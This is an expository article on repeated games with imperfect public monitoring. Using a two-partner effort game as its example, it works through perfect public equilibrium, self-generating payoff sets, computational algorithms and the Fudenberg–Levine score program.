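# Self-generating payoff sets and the Fudenberg–Levine–Maskin folk theorem under imperfect public monitoring

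## Repeated games with noisy public signals

A repeated game models a long-run relationship in which the same players face the same decision every period and can base each choice on what happened earlier. Economists apply the model to cartels, firms and their suppliers, informal insurance and the credibility of governments. Players can sustain cooperation that would collapse in a single encounter, because they can later reward good behaviour and punish bad.

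Players need information to reward or retaliate, though, and they often cannot see what the others did. Members of a cartel choose their outputs in private and observe only the market price, which random demand also moves. Colleagues on a joint project see whether it succeeded but not how hard each of them tried. Game theorists call this imperfect public monitoring. After each period, all players see the same signal, whose probabilities depend on their actions. The theory is about which average payoffs the players can sustain in equilibrium when this signal is their only information about each other's actions.

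Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed which payoffs patient players can sustain when they observe one another's actions. Also in 1986, Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti published an article on cartels that treated noisy signals recursively, splitting each equilibrium payoff into a current payoff and a promised future payoff. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) developed the general theory in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*. Fudenberg and Levine (1994), in *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players*, gave an algorithm for the limit of the equilibrium payoffs as long-run players become very patient. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, found conditions on the signal under which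 very patient players lose almost nothing to noise. The algorithm had already appeared in Fudenberg and Levine (1989), *Equilibrium Payoffs with Long-Run and Short-Run Players and Imperfect Public Information*, which built it on techniques from a manuscript version of the Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin article.

### The model

The stage game is the one-period game repeated in every period. It has players 1 to N, each with a finite set of actions. An action profile a lists one action for every player, and uᵢ(a) is player i's expected payoff from it. Player i may also randomize by choosing a mixed action αᵢ, which is a probability distribution over i's actions. Payoffs from mixed actions are expectations over the actions drawn.

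In each period, all players choose actions simultaneously and then see a public signal y from a finite set Y. When the action profile is a, signal y occurs with probability p(y|a). Players remember their own actions but never directly see anyone else's. Nothing else links one period to the next, so the past matters only to the extent that players let their behaviour depend on it. Observed actions are the special case in which the signal reveals the whole profile.

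Players care about the average discounted payoff

(1 − δ) · [uᵢ(a¹) + δ uᵢ(a²) + δ² uᵢ(a³) + …],

where aᵗ is the profile in period t and the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on next period's payoff relative to this period's. Patient players have δ near 1. The factor 1 − δ in front keeps the total on the scale of the stage game: someone who receives 2 in every period has an average payoff of 2, whatever δ is. It also means that

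average payoff = (1 − δ) · (today's payoff) + δ · (average payoff from tomorrow on).

At δ = 0.9, today has a weight of one tenth and the entire future nine tenths.

Public randomization simplifies the theory by letting all players see a random draw at the start of each period and condition their play on it. For example, two partners can toss a coin to decide who rests. *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (2024) uses this common assumption because it makes the set of equilibrium payoffs convex. Patient players can often do nearly as well without it by alternating between profiles in the right proportions.

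### A partnership game

The running example comes from Wolitzky's (2024) MIT lectures, *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*. Two partners each choose effort (E) or shirking (S). Action profiles, such as ES, and payoff pairs both list partner 1 first.

| | Partner 2: E | Partner 2: S |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner 1: E** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Partner 1: S** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Shirking raises a partner's own payoff by 1, whatever the other partner does, and lowers the other's payoff by 3. If they play only once, both therefore shirk and get 0, though both would prefer the payoff of 2 that each gets when both exert effort.

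The game has two versions with different signals. In version A, the partners see one binary signal about the joint project, which is good with probability 0.9 if both work, 0.6 if one works and 0.3 if neither does. In version B, they see a separate binary signal for each partner, which is good with probability 0.9 if that partner worked and 0.6 if not. These two signals are independent given the actions, so the probability of each of the four possible outcomes is the product of the individual signal probabilities.

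| Actions | A: good | B: both good | B: only 1's good | B: only 2's good | B: both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EE | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| ES | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| SE | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| SS | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

In version A the rows for ES and SE are identical, so a bad signal is equally strong evidence against both partners. In version B the rows differ, so a bad signal about partner 1 is evidence against partner 1 specifically. That evidence is still weak, because the signal appears one time in ten even when partner 1 makes an effort.

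There is an apparent problem with all this. People usually notice their own payoffs, and a partner who worked and received −1 instead of 2 would know at once that the other had shirked. The signal would then be beside the point. The standard resolution, which Wolitzky and Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, both adopt, is to treat the numbers in the matrix as expected payoffs. What a player actually receives is rᵢ(aᵢ, y), which depends only on the player's own action and the public signal, and the matrix entry is its average:

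uᵢ(a) = Σ p(y|a) rᵢ(aᵢ, y), summed over all signals y.

Version A has such payoffs. A partner who works must get 2 on average when the good signal has probability 0.9, and −1 when it has probability 0.6. The only solution is 3 after a good signal and −7 after a bad one. The same calculation for a shirker gives 7 and −3. One can interpret these as the payoffs from a project that is worth 7 to each partner if it goes well and −3 if it goes badly, with effort costing 4, so a partner learns nothing from his realized payoff beyond the signal.

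Version B needs different realized payoffs to produce the same matrix. Suppose that each partner receives the other's output, which is worth 4 if the other's signal is good and −6 if it is bad, and that effort costs 1. A player whose partner works then expects 0.9 · 4 − 0.1 · 6 = 3, minus 1 if the player also works. Wolitzky warns that comparing two signals while holding expected payoffs fixed implicitly changes the realized payoffs.

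### Feasible payoffs and the minmax

A payoff vector is feasible if it is a weighted average of the stage game's payoff vectors. In the partnership game the feasible set is the quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (−1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, −1).

Not all of it is a candidate for equilibrium, because no player will accept less than he or she can secure alone. Player i's minmax payoff is

min over α₋ᵢ of [ max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) ],

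where α₋ᵢ stands for the mixed actions of all the other players, who randomize independently of one another. The others choose first, to do as much damage as they can, and player i replies as well as possible. Allowing them to randomize can lower the figure considerably. In matching pennies, where a player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 otherwise, an opponent who must commit to heads or tails concedes 1, while one who picks each side half the time holds the player to 0.

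In the partnership game, if partner 2 works with probability e, partner 1's best reply is to shirk, which gives a payoff of 3e. Partner 2 minimizes this payoff by never working, so the minmax payoff is 0 for each partner.

V* denotes the set of feasible payoff vectors that give every player at least their minmax payoff. Here that payoff is 0, so V* is the part of the quadrilateral where neither partner gets less than 0. The edge from (−1, 3) to (2, 2) crosses the vertical axis at 8/3, and by symmetry the edge from (2, 2) to (3, −1) crosses the horizontal axis at 8/3. V* therefore has the corners (0, 0), (0, 8/3), (2, 2) and (8/3, 0). To reach (0, 8/3), the partners would play ES two thirds of the time and EE the remaining third.

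### The folk theorem with observed actions

A folk theorem states that sufficiently patient players can sustain every payoff vector in V*, or at least every one that gives each player strictly more than the minmax. It is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew an early version before anyone published it.

Suppose for the moment that the partners see each other's actions. They can then use a grim trigger, in which each partner works as long as both have always worked and shirks forever once anyone has shirked. If both follow it, the punishment never occurs and each gets the full 2 in every period. A partner who deviates gets 3 today and 0 in every later period, a discounted average of 3(1 − δ), so the threat deters shirking whenever δ is at least 1/3.

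The threat is credible because mutual shirking is an equilibrium of the stage game. James Friedman used this kind of reversion to sustain any feasible payoffs that every player prefers to those of some stage-game equilibrium. Sustaining payoffs down to the minmax level is harder, because the players who inflict a minmax punishment may suffer more from it than the culprit and prefer to stop. Fudenberg and Maskin solved this for two players by having them minmax each other for a limited number of periods before returning to cooperation. A deviation during the punishment restarts it.

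With three or more players, there may be no profile that minmaxes everyone at once. The punishers then need a later reward for punishing that does not also reward the deviator. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore assumed that V* has as many dimensions as there are players. Some condition of this kind is necessary. In their counterexample, three players always receive identical payoffs, and although the minmax payoff is 0, no equilibrium with credible threats gives them less than 1/4, however patient they are.

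### Punishment without a deviation

In version A, the partners see only the project's signal. The closest strategy to the old one is to work until the first bad signal and shirk forever after. But even when both partners work, a bad signal arrives with probability 0.1, so they will eventually punish each other although both know that nobody has deviated. They still have to carry out the punishment, because if a bad signal had no consequences, neither would have a reason to work.

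The cost is easy to compute. While cooperation lasts, each partner's average payoff v satisfies

v = (1 − δ) · 2 + δ · 0.9 · v, and so v = 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 0.9δ).

Shirking once gains a player 1 today but lowers the probability that cooperation continues from 0.9 to 0.6. Shirking is unprofitable if 0.3δv ≥ 1 − δ, which holds when δ ≥ 2/3.

| Discount factor δ | Average payoff, actions observed | Average payoff, version A |
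|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.999 | 2 | 0.02 |

More patient partners do worse here, because the first bad signal comes after ten periods on average whatever δ is, and greater patience gives those periods less weight relative to the endless shirking that follows. Milder punishments waste less. In Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model of a cartel, firms respond to a low price with a price war of fixed length and then resume collusion. As Levin notes, these firms still cannot achieve full monopoly profits, because price wars break out in equilibrium.

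Some loss is unavoidable at any δ below 1, in both version A and version B. Levin gives the argument in general form. The partners can average exactly (2, 2) only by playing EE in every period, so they would have to continue with (2, 2) after every signal that can occur. Every signal can occur whatever they do, so their future payoffs would not depend on the signal, and each would shirk to gain the extra 1. With noise, a folk theorem can therefore establish (2, 2) only as a limit of equilibrium payoffs as δ tends to 1. Whether payoffs approach that limit depends on the signal.

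### Perfect public equilibrium

Answering this question requires an equilibrium concept suited to noisy signals. Subgame perfection, the usual way to rule out empty threats, is of little help here. Players do not observe each other's actions, so the repeated game often has no proper subgames in which to test a threat.

The theory avoids this problem by focusing on public strategies, which depend only on the public history, the list of past signals. A perfect public equilibrium (PPE) is a profile of public strategies that are mutual best responses from every public history onward, including histories that should never arise. The trigger strategies of version A form a PPE whenever δ is at least 2/3.

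Public strategies ignore a player's memory of his or her own past actions, but a player whose opponents all use public strategies gains nothing from that memory. Suppose partner 2 uses a public strategy, and compare two situations in which partner 1 has seen the same signals but acted differently. Given those signals, partner 1's past actions don't affect partner 2's future play, the probabilities of later signals, or later payoffs. Partner 1 therefore faces the same decision problem in both situations, and a plan that is optimal in one is optimal in the other. Choosing one such plan for each public history gives a best response that is itself a public strategy.

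Wolitzky shows that every pure-strategy sequential equilibrium, a broader notion that also allows for private memories, has the same outcome as some PPE. The restriction to public strategies therefore excludes no pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes. When players randomize, equilibria in private strategies can sometimes achieve payoffs that no PPE achieves. In a PPE, however, no player gets less than the minmax payoff, because after any public history each player knows which mixed actions the opponents are about to use and can reply optimally in every period.

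E(δ) denotes the set of all PPE payoff vectors at discount factor δ. Players can predict one another's play from the public history alone, so the continuation strategies after any public history also form a PPE of the same repeated game. The players' expected payoffs from tomorrow on therefore also belong to E(δ), whatever today's signal.

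## Self-generating sets of payoffs

Abreu and colleagues used the recursive structure of PPE to develop a method for finding equilibrium payoffs without first writing down strategies. One picks a set of payoff vectors and checks a single period. For each vector in the set, there must be actions today and promised future payoffs that together deliver it. The promised payoffs must come from the same set, and the actions must be optimal for the players given those promises. If these conditions hold, every vector in the set is an equilibrium payoff.

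### Enforcing actions and decomposing payoffs

Let W be a set of payoff vectors. A continuation payoff w(y) is the vector of average payoffs that the players expect from next period on after signal y. An action profile α, which may be mixed, is enforceable on W if one can choose a w(y) in W for every signal y such that no player wants to deviate. Formally, each action that player i uses with positive probability must maximize

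(1 − δ) uᵢ(aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) + δ Σ p(y|aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) wᵢ(y)

over all of i's actions aᵢ, where the sum runs over the signals. This makes α a Nash equilibrium of a one-period game whose payoffs include the promises.

A payoff vector v is decomposable on W if some w with values in W enforces some profile α and also satisfies the accounting identity

v = (1 − δ) u(α) + δ Σ p(y|α) w(y).

Wolitzky calls this identity "promise keeping". The players enter the period with a promise of v, and today's payoffs and the new promises must add up to v.

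For a discount factor δ, the operator B maps a set W to B(δ, W), the set of all payoff vectors decomposable on W. A set W is self-generating if W ⊂ B(δ, W), meaning that every point of W is decomposable on W.

Levin compares this to an employer who cannot see a worker's effort and ties pay to results. In a repeated game, however, no court enforces the rewards, so they can only be payoffs that the players will later have reason to give one another. Self-generation is a way to guarantee that they will have that reason.

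At δ = 0.9, the trigger strategies of version A use two promises, (1.05, 1.05) while cooperation lasts and (0, 0) once it has ended. The partners support (1.05, 1.05) by playing EE and promising (1.05, 1.05) again after a good signal and (0, 0) after a bad one. They support (0, 0) by playing SS and promising (0, 0) again whatever happens. The set of these two points is therefore self-generating.

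### Equilibrium payoffs generate themselves

E(δ) is self-generating. Take any v in E(δ) and a PPE that yields it. Let α be the profile the players use in the first period, and let w(y) be their expected payoffs from the second period on after signal y. The accounting identity holds by the definition of average payoffs. Nobody gains by deviating in the first period, so w enforces α. Since play after each signal is itself a PPE, every w(y) lies in E(δ). So v is decomposable on E(δ).

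The method is useful because the converse also holds. If W is bounded and self-generating, then W ⊂ B(δ, W) ⊂ E(δ). The proof constructs an equilibrium with payoff v for any v in B(δ, W).

Given a profile α and promises w that decompose v, the players use α in the first period. After signal y, their promise is w(y), which lies in W and therefore in B(δ, W). It therefore has its own decomposition, with a profile for the second period and new promises for the third. Repeating this step gives instructions after every public history. Players need only track the current promise and update it after each signal. *Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring* (van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame, 2013) uses this procedure to let each player calculate the next action separately and in real time, so nobody has to work out the whole strategy in advance.

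It remains to show that these strategies deliver v and that nobody wants to depart from them. Substituting each promise's decomposition into the one before it gives, after T periods,

v = (expected discounted payoffs from the first T periods) + δᵀ · (expected promise still outstanding).

The outstanding promise lies in the bounded set W, so the last term goes to zero as T grows. The players therefore receive v, and by the same argument they receive the current promise after any public history.

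Enforcement ensures that a player cannot gain by taking a different action today and then returning to the prescribed strategy. The player would get today's payoff plus the promises attached to the signals, and the prescribed action already maximizes that sum. A player could also plan a longer series of deviations, each of which makes sense only because of the others. By the one-shot deviation principle, such a series cannot be profitable if no single deviation is ever profitable.

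Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, proves the one-shot deviation principle for observed actions, and the same reasoning works when the other players use public strategies. Suppose no single deviation is profitable, but some elaborate deviation gains a player ε. Payoffs in any one period differ by at most M, so behaviour more than T periods ahead accounts for at most δᵀM of the gain, which is less than ε/2 if T is large. The player could therefore return to the prescribed strategy after T periods and still gain more than ε/2. Deviating in the last of those T periods and conforming afterwards is a single deviation, so the player loses nothing by conforming in that period too. Repeating this argument for each earlier period removes every deviation without lowering the player's payoff, which contradicts the supposed gain.

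Without discounting, a strategy can be suboptimal even though no single change improves it. For example, if a player receives 1 for choosing an action infinitely often and 0 otherwise, never choosing it yields 0, and so does choosing it once.

### Promises that nobody ever pays

The assumption that W is bounded rules out a kind of Ponzi scheme. Suppose the partners shirk today and promise themselves 100 each. Shirking contributes nothing, so at δ = 0.9 they have to promise 111.1 for tomorrow. Tomorrow they shirk again and promise 123.5 for the following day. In general, they support a payoff v by promising v/δ, then v/δ², and so on. Each step satisfies the accounting identity, and shirking is always optimal because the promises do not depend on the signal. The set of all vectors (v, v) with v ≥ 0 therefore generates itself, although the partners never receive anything. After T periods the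 outstanding promise is v/δᵀ, which is worth v after discounting by δᵀ, so the last term in the expansion above never shrinks.

Feasible payoffs are bounded, so E(δ) is too. Since it generates itself, the two results together give

E(δ) = B(δ, E(δ)),

and E(δ) contains every other bounded self-generating set. It is a fixed point of B, as the value function in dynamic programming is a fixed point of Bellman's equation. In ordinary dynamic programming with discounting there is only one bounded solution. Here there can be several, and in the partnership game the single point (0, 0) is one of them. *Value-Set Iteration* (2025), which computes correlated equilibria of games whose payoffs also depend on a changing state, draws the same contrast with two-player zero-sum games. There the update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two candidate solutions closer together, and this forces a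 unique fixed point. An operator on sets of payoffs is only monotone, so one has to look for its largest fixed point.

### The best symmetric equilibrium of version A

In a strongly symmetric equilibrium, both partners take the same action after every history. They then always have the same continuation payoff, and one number v can stand for the vector (v, v). In version A at δ = 0.9, the whole segment from 0 to 5/3 generates itself:

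| Promised payoff v | Actions today | Promise after good | Promise after bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.5 | SS | v/0.9 | v/0.9 |
| above 1.5, up to 5/3 | EE | 5/3 − (5/3 − v)/0.9 | 1.296 − (5/3 − v)/0.9 |

At the top of the segment, the partners work, keep the promise of 5/3 after a good signal and reduce it to about 1.296 after a bad one. A partner who works gets

0.1 · 2 + 0.9 · (0.9 · 1.667 + 0.1 · 1.296) = 1.667,

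and one who shirks gets

0.1 · 3 + 0.9 · (0.6 · 1.667 + 0.4 · 1.296) = 1.667.

Working is only just optimal. For a promise slightly below 5/3, the partners also work and lower both continuation payoffs by the same amount, which leaves the incentive to work unchanged. For a promise v of at most 1.5, the partners shirk, which needs no incentives because shirking is already a best reply. The continuation payoff is then v/0.9, which stays within the segment.

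The resulting behaviour is fairly forgiving. After a bad signal at the top, the promised payoff falls to 1.296. The partners shirk for two periods as it rises to 1.440 and then 1.600, after which they work again. Even if every signal is good, the shortfall from 5/3 grows by a ninth in each working period, and after nine good signals in a row the partners have to shirk once more to reduce it.

No strongly symmetric equilibrium does better than 5/3. To see why, write p for the probability of a good signal when both work and q for the probability when one shirks, and let v̄ be the highest strongly symmetric payoff. If the promises after good and bad signals differ by g, deterring a deviation that gains 1 today requires

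δ(p − q)g ≥ 1 − δ.

The promise after a good signal cannot exceed v̄, and with probability 1 − p the partners lose g. Hence

v̄ ≤ 2(1 − δ) + δv̄ − δ(1 − p)g.

Using the smallest g that deters shirking, and solving for v̄, gives

v̄ ≤ 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q).

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the bound is 2 − 0.1/0.3 = 5/3. Randomizing does not raise it, because if each partner works with probability e, the same calculation gives at most 4e − 7/3, which is highest at e = 1.

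The loss does not depend on the discount factor. More patient partners need a smaller punishment per bad signal relative to their whole future, but one period's payoff is also a smaller part of that future, and the two effects cancel exactly. The loss depends only on the signal and equals the chance of a bad signal when both work, divided by the increase in that chance when one of them shirks. Patience matters only because the punishment is available only if the partners are patient enough, which here means δ ≥ 2/3.

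Wolitzky reaches the same payoff with a "tolerant grim trigger". The partners work until a bad signal arrives, then use a public random draw to decide whether to forgive it or shirk forever. At δ = 0.9 they forgive with probability 7/9, which gives the required continuation payoff of 7/9 · 5/3 ≈ 1.296. At δ = 0.99 only about one bad signal in fifty ends cooperation. Each partner still gets 5/3, whereas the ordinary trigger strategies would give each 0.18.

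Version B's separate signals don't raise this figure if both partners must always be punished together. The most efficient scheme is then to punish them only when both signals are bad. That happens with probability 0.01 when both work and 0.04 when one shirks, so the loss is 0.01/(0.04 − 0.01), again one third. Knowing whose signal was bad helps only if the partners can be treated differently.

### Larger sets, more patience and better signals

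B is monotone in W: if W ⊂ W′, then B(δ, W) ⊂ B(δ, W′), because any continuation payoffs available in W are also available in W′.

A self-generating set can stop being self-generating when players become more patient, that is, when δ rises. Levin studies strategies for a noisy prisoners' dilemma in which players cooperate if the last signal was good and defect if it was bad. These strategies form an equilibrium only for an intermediate range of discount factors. In version A the range shrinks to the single value δ = 5/6, where the two promised payoff pairs are (1, 1) and (5/3, 5/3). At a lower δ, players would defect when they should cooperate, and at a higher δ, they would cooperate when they should defect, in the hope of a good signal.

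The two-point set has no promises in between with which to weaken the incentives. If W is convex, it does, and the following holds: when δ < δ′, every point of W that is decomposable on W at δ is also decomposable on W at δ′. For the proof, let α and w decompose v at δ, and define new promises

w′(y) = (1 − θ)v + θw(y), where θ = δ(1 − δ′) / [δ′(1 − δ)].

Since θ lies between 0 and 1, each w′(y) is a weighted average of two points of W and so belongs to W. Substituting w′ into the accounting identity at δ′ gives v again. Replacing δ and w with δ′ and w′ multiplies each player's gain from any deviation by the positive factor (1 − δ′)/(1 − δ), so unprofitable deviations stay unprofitable. When players are more patient, their promised payoffs vary less with the signal. For example, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 gives θ = 1/11, and the cut in the promised payoff after a bad signal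 at the top of version A's segment falls from 0.370 to 0.034.

Applying this result to W = E(δ) shows that E(δ) ⊂ E(δ′) if E(δ) is convex. Public randomization guarantees that E(δ) is convex, because the operator then also includes all weighted averages of the points in B(δ, W). The earlier theorems still hold. In Version A at δ = 0.7, shirking today supports symmetric promised payoffs up to 1.17 and working supports those from 1.5 upwards. Neither supports 1.3, but a public random draw between 0 and 5/3 does. Wolitzky notes that, without public randomization, Yamamoto found games in which E(δ) is neither convex nor monotone for discount factors arbitrarily close to 1.

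Better information helps in a similar way. One signal is a garbling of another if someone who saw only the second could imitate the first by adding noise. Kandori showed in 1992 that, when W is convex, replacing a signal with a garbling of it cannot enlarge B(δ, W). The proof assigns to each original signal the average of the promises that would have followed its noisy version. This result does not rank the two versions of the partnership game, because imitating version A's signal from version B's would require announcing "good" with probability 1.1 whenever both individual signals were good.

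Public randomization also lets players limit their promises to extreme points of E(δ), the points that are not averages of other points in the set. They can replace any other promise with a lottery over extreme points that has the same average, without changing payoffs or incentives. Economists call this the bang-bang property. Strongly symmetric equilibria have only two extreme points, the best and worst payoffs, which is why the tolerant grim trigger needs only those two. The property can fail with finitely many signals and no public draw, but when the signal varies continuously, fine differences in it can replace the lottery. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, used this to show that a cartel needs only two output levels and a division of possible prices into two regions. In a 1986 working paper, Abreu and colleagues extended the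 property to asymmetric games and showed when optimal rewards must take this form. The set of extreme points can be large in those games, so the property makes analysis by hand much less simple than in the symmetric case.

### Computing the set at a given discount factor

The operator also gives a procedure for finding E(δ). Let W₀ be the set of all feasible payoffs, and compute W₁ = B(δ, W₀), W₂ = B(δ, W₁) and so on, including weighted averages if there is public randomization. Averages of feasible payoffs are feasible, so W₁ lies inside W₀, and by monotonicity each later set lies inside the one before. Every set in the sequence contains E(δ), because W₀ does and each application of B preserves the inclusion while leaving E(δ) unchanged.

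The sets Wₖ shrink to exactly E(δ). If a payoff v belongs to every Wₖ, then for each k some profile and promises from Wₖ decompose it. Because there are finitely many actions and signals and all the sets are closed and bounded, some subsequence of these profiles and promises converges. The limiting promises belong to every Wₖ, and they enforce the limiting profile because the incentive constraints are weak inequalities. The intersection of the Wₖ is therefore a bounded self-generating set, so it lies inside E(δ).

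For the strongly symmetric equilibria of version A, one can follow the calculation by hand. The starting segment runs from 0 to 2, and after k rounds its upper end is 5/3 + δᵏ/3. Getting within 0.01 of the limit, 5/3, takes 34 rounds at δ = 0.9 and 349 at δ = 0.99. The iteration converges more slowly as players become more patient, which is one practical reason for using a different method to study the limit as δ tends to 1.

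With asymmetric payoffs, the sets have two or more dimensions and their shapes can be very complicated. Most progress has been on games with observed actions. Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin (2003), in *Computing Supergame Equilibria*, bound the equilibrium set between a convex set that contains it and another that it contains, so the gap between them measures the error. Abreu and Sannikov (2014), in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with perfect monitoring*, showed that with two players and public randomization, the set of pure-strategy equilibrium payoffs has at most three extreme points for each action profile, or at most twelve in total when each player has two actions. However, Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov (2020), in *Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring*, give an example with more than two players and a changing state in which the number of extreme points is infinite.

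In 2012, Goldlücke and Kranz published an algorithm for noisy signals that requires players to be able to pay each other money openly. Karabegovic's *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* doesn't require payments but limits the players to pure strategies. Each round of the algorithm starts from a convex polygon of possible promises. The program describes the polygon's edges as linear inequalities and adds the incentive constraints for one action profile, which are also linear. It calculates the payoffs that this profile can support, does the same for the other profiles, and takes the convex hull of all the results. The corners of that hull define the polygon for the next round.

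Karabegovic tested the program on the partnership game's payoff matrix with a much weaker signal, which is good with probability 2/3 when both partners work, 1/2 when one works and 1/4 when neither does. For this signal, the formula 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q) gives 0, so partners who always act alike can do no better than shirk forever. A search limited to symmetric payoffs would miss any gain they might make by acting differently from each other. The program finds that permanent shirking is the only equilibrium outcome when δ is 0.8 or below.

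At δ = 0.9 the number of corners grows so fast that the exact calculation took about 64 hours to reach round 17. With an option that deletes nearly redundant corners, the run took about ten minutes and met its stopping rule in round 44. Stopping the exact calculation after finitely many rounds gives a set that contains all the equilibrium payoffs and may contain others. The faster version may leave some equilibrium payoffs out, because deleting corners from a convex polygon makes it smaller. There is also no matching inner approximation yet to show how far off the result is. The program handles up to three actions per player and four signals.

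In special classes of games, one can find self-generating sets at a fixed δ without iteration. Van der Schaar and colleagues consider resources that people cannot efficiently use at the same time, such as a radio channel that is worth most when one person uses it alone. Each player has a favourite outcome, and the payoffs of every other outcome lie below the plane through the payoffs of these favourites. They give necessary and sufficient conditions, including an explicit lower bound on δ, for the set of payoffs that give each player at least a chosen minimum to be self-generating, even with only two signals. The partnership game is outside this class because each partner's favourite outcome, shirking while the other works, gives the pair a total of 2, while working together gives them 4.

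## The score program and the upper bound on equilibrium payoffs

One can bound the payoffs of patient players without knowing the shape of E(δ). Suppose the partners play the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. After any signal, their continuation payoffs also come from an equilibrium, so the new total cannot exceed the original one. Fudenberg and Levine kept only this restriction on continuation payoffs. The result is a linear program, often simple enough to solve by hand, whose solutions bound E(δ) at every discount factor.

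### A program for each direction

A direction λ is a list of weights on the players' payoffs, not all zero, and λ·v = λ₁v₁ + … + λ_N v_N is the weighted payoff of the vector v. In the partnership game, the weights (1, 1) give the partners' total payoff and (1, 0) gives partner 1's payoff. Maximizing in the direction (−1, 0) minimizes partner 1's payoff.

Fix an action profile α, a direction λ and a discount factor δ. The program is to choose a payoff vector v and a continuation payoff w(y) for each signal so as to

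maximize λ·v, subject to

(a) vᵢ = (1 − δ) uᵢ(aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) + δ Σ p(y|aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) wᵢ(y), for every player i and every action aᵢ that i uses with positive probability;

(b) vᵢ ≥ (1 − δ) uᵢ(aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) + δ Σ p(y|aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) wᵢ(y), for every other action aᵢ of player i;

(c) λ·w(y) ≤ λ·v, for every signal y.

Constraints (a) and (b) are the accounting identity and the incentive constraints of the previous section. Constraint (c) replaces the requirement that continuation payoffs come from the equilibrium set. It allows any vector whose weighted payoff is no higher than v's, even one that no play of the game could produce, such as a loss of a million for each partner.

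The maximum is the score of α in direction λ, written k*(α, λ). If no v and w satisfy the constraints, the score is −∞. This happens, for example, when a player would gain today by switching to an action with the same signal probabilities, because no continuation payoffs can deter the switch.

Constraint (c) confines the continuation payoffs to a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a straight boundary. The boundary runs through v at right angles to λ. Solving the program means moving this boundary as far as possible in the direction λ while a point on it can still be generated with continuation payoffs from the half-space behind it.

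### Removing the discount factor

The program mentions δ, but its value does not depend on it. To see this, measure each continuation payoff by its distance from v and rescale it:

x(y) = [δ / (1 − δ)] · (w(y) − v), or equivalently w(y) = v + [(1 − δ) / δ] · x(y).

The vector x(y) is the change in the players' prospects after signal y, in units of one period's payoff. Substituting it into the accounting identity gives

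vᵢ = (1 − δ) uᵢ(aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) + δvᵢ + (1 − δ) Σ p(y|aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) xᵢ(y).

Subtracting δvᵢ from both sides and dividing by 1 − δ removes the discount factor. The same steps work for (b), and (c) reduces to a condition on x alone. The program becomes: choose v and x to maximize λ·v, subject to

(a′) vᵢ = uᵢ(aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) + Σ p(y|aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) xᵢ(y), for every action aᵢ that player i uses;

(b′) vᵢ ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) + Σ p(y|aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) xᵢ(y), for every other action aᵢ;

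(c′) λ·x(y) ≤ 0, for every signal y.

For any δ strictly between 0 and 1, each w corresponds to exactly one x. The same payoff vectors v are therefore available at every discount factor, so the score does not depend on δ.

Fudenberg and Levine prove this by converting continuation payoffs for one discount factor into continuation payoffs for another, using the averaging formula used earlier to show that E(δ) grows with δ. The earlier argument worked only for increases in δ, because the new continuation payoffs had to lie between v and the old ones. In a half-space with v on its boundary, continuation payoffs can also move directly away from v without leaving the half-space, so the conversion works for decreases in δ too.

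In its new form, the program describes a game played once. The players choose their actions, the signal y appears, and player i receives a payment xᵢ(y), which is a fine if negative. Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2009), in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*, require v to be a Nash equilibrium payoff of the one-shot game with these payments added. Wolitzky calls this a static contracting problem. The problem is to find how well a group can do with contracts that depend only on the signal.

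Under (c′), continuation play can move value between players or destroy it by sending everyone into a bad equilibrium, but it cannot create value, because v is already the best the players can do in direction λ.

"Value" here is the weighted total, so how one partner's gain must be offset depends on the direction λ. With λ = (1, 1), if one partner gains, the other must lose at least as much. With λ = (1, 2), if partner 2 gains 1, partner 1 must lose at least 2. With λ = (1, −1), a gain for partner 2 counts as a loss, so the constraint allows both partners to receive equal bonuses.

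### The cost of incentives

A profile's score can never exceed its weighted payoff in the stage game. For a mixed profile, first average (a′) over each player's own actions. Then multiply player i's equation by λᵢ and add up over the players:

λ·v = λ·u(α) + Σ p(y|α) λ·x(y).

By (c′), no term in the sum is positive, and therefore

k*(α, λ) ≤ λ·u(α).

The gap between the two sides is the expected value that the players have to destroy to give one another incentives. Fudenberg and Levine make the same point in their proof, in terms of the original program. Since v is an average of today's payoff u(α) and the continuation payoffs, today's payoff cannot be worse than v in direction λ if none of the continuation payoffs is better than v in that direction.

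If the players can enforce α with payments that satisfy λ·x(y) = 0 after every signal, the sum in the equation above is zero and the score equals λ·u(α), so enforcement does not reduce the score. This is called orthogonal enforcement because each x(y) is at right angles to λ.

Version B of the partnership game, which has a separate signal for each partner, allows this for the profile EE in the direction (1, 1). Each partner pays the other 10/3 whenever the payer's own signal is bad. When both work, each expects to pay 1/3 and receive 1/3, so both still get 2. Shirking gains a partner 1 but raises the chance of having to pay from 0.1 to 0.4, which raises the expected payment by 0.3 · 10/3 = 1. Working is therefore optimal. The payments always sum to zero, so EE has the full score of 4.

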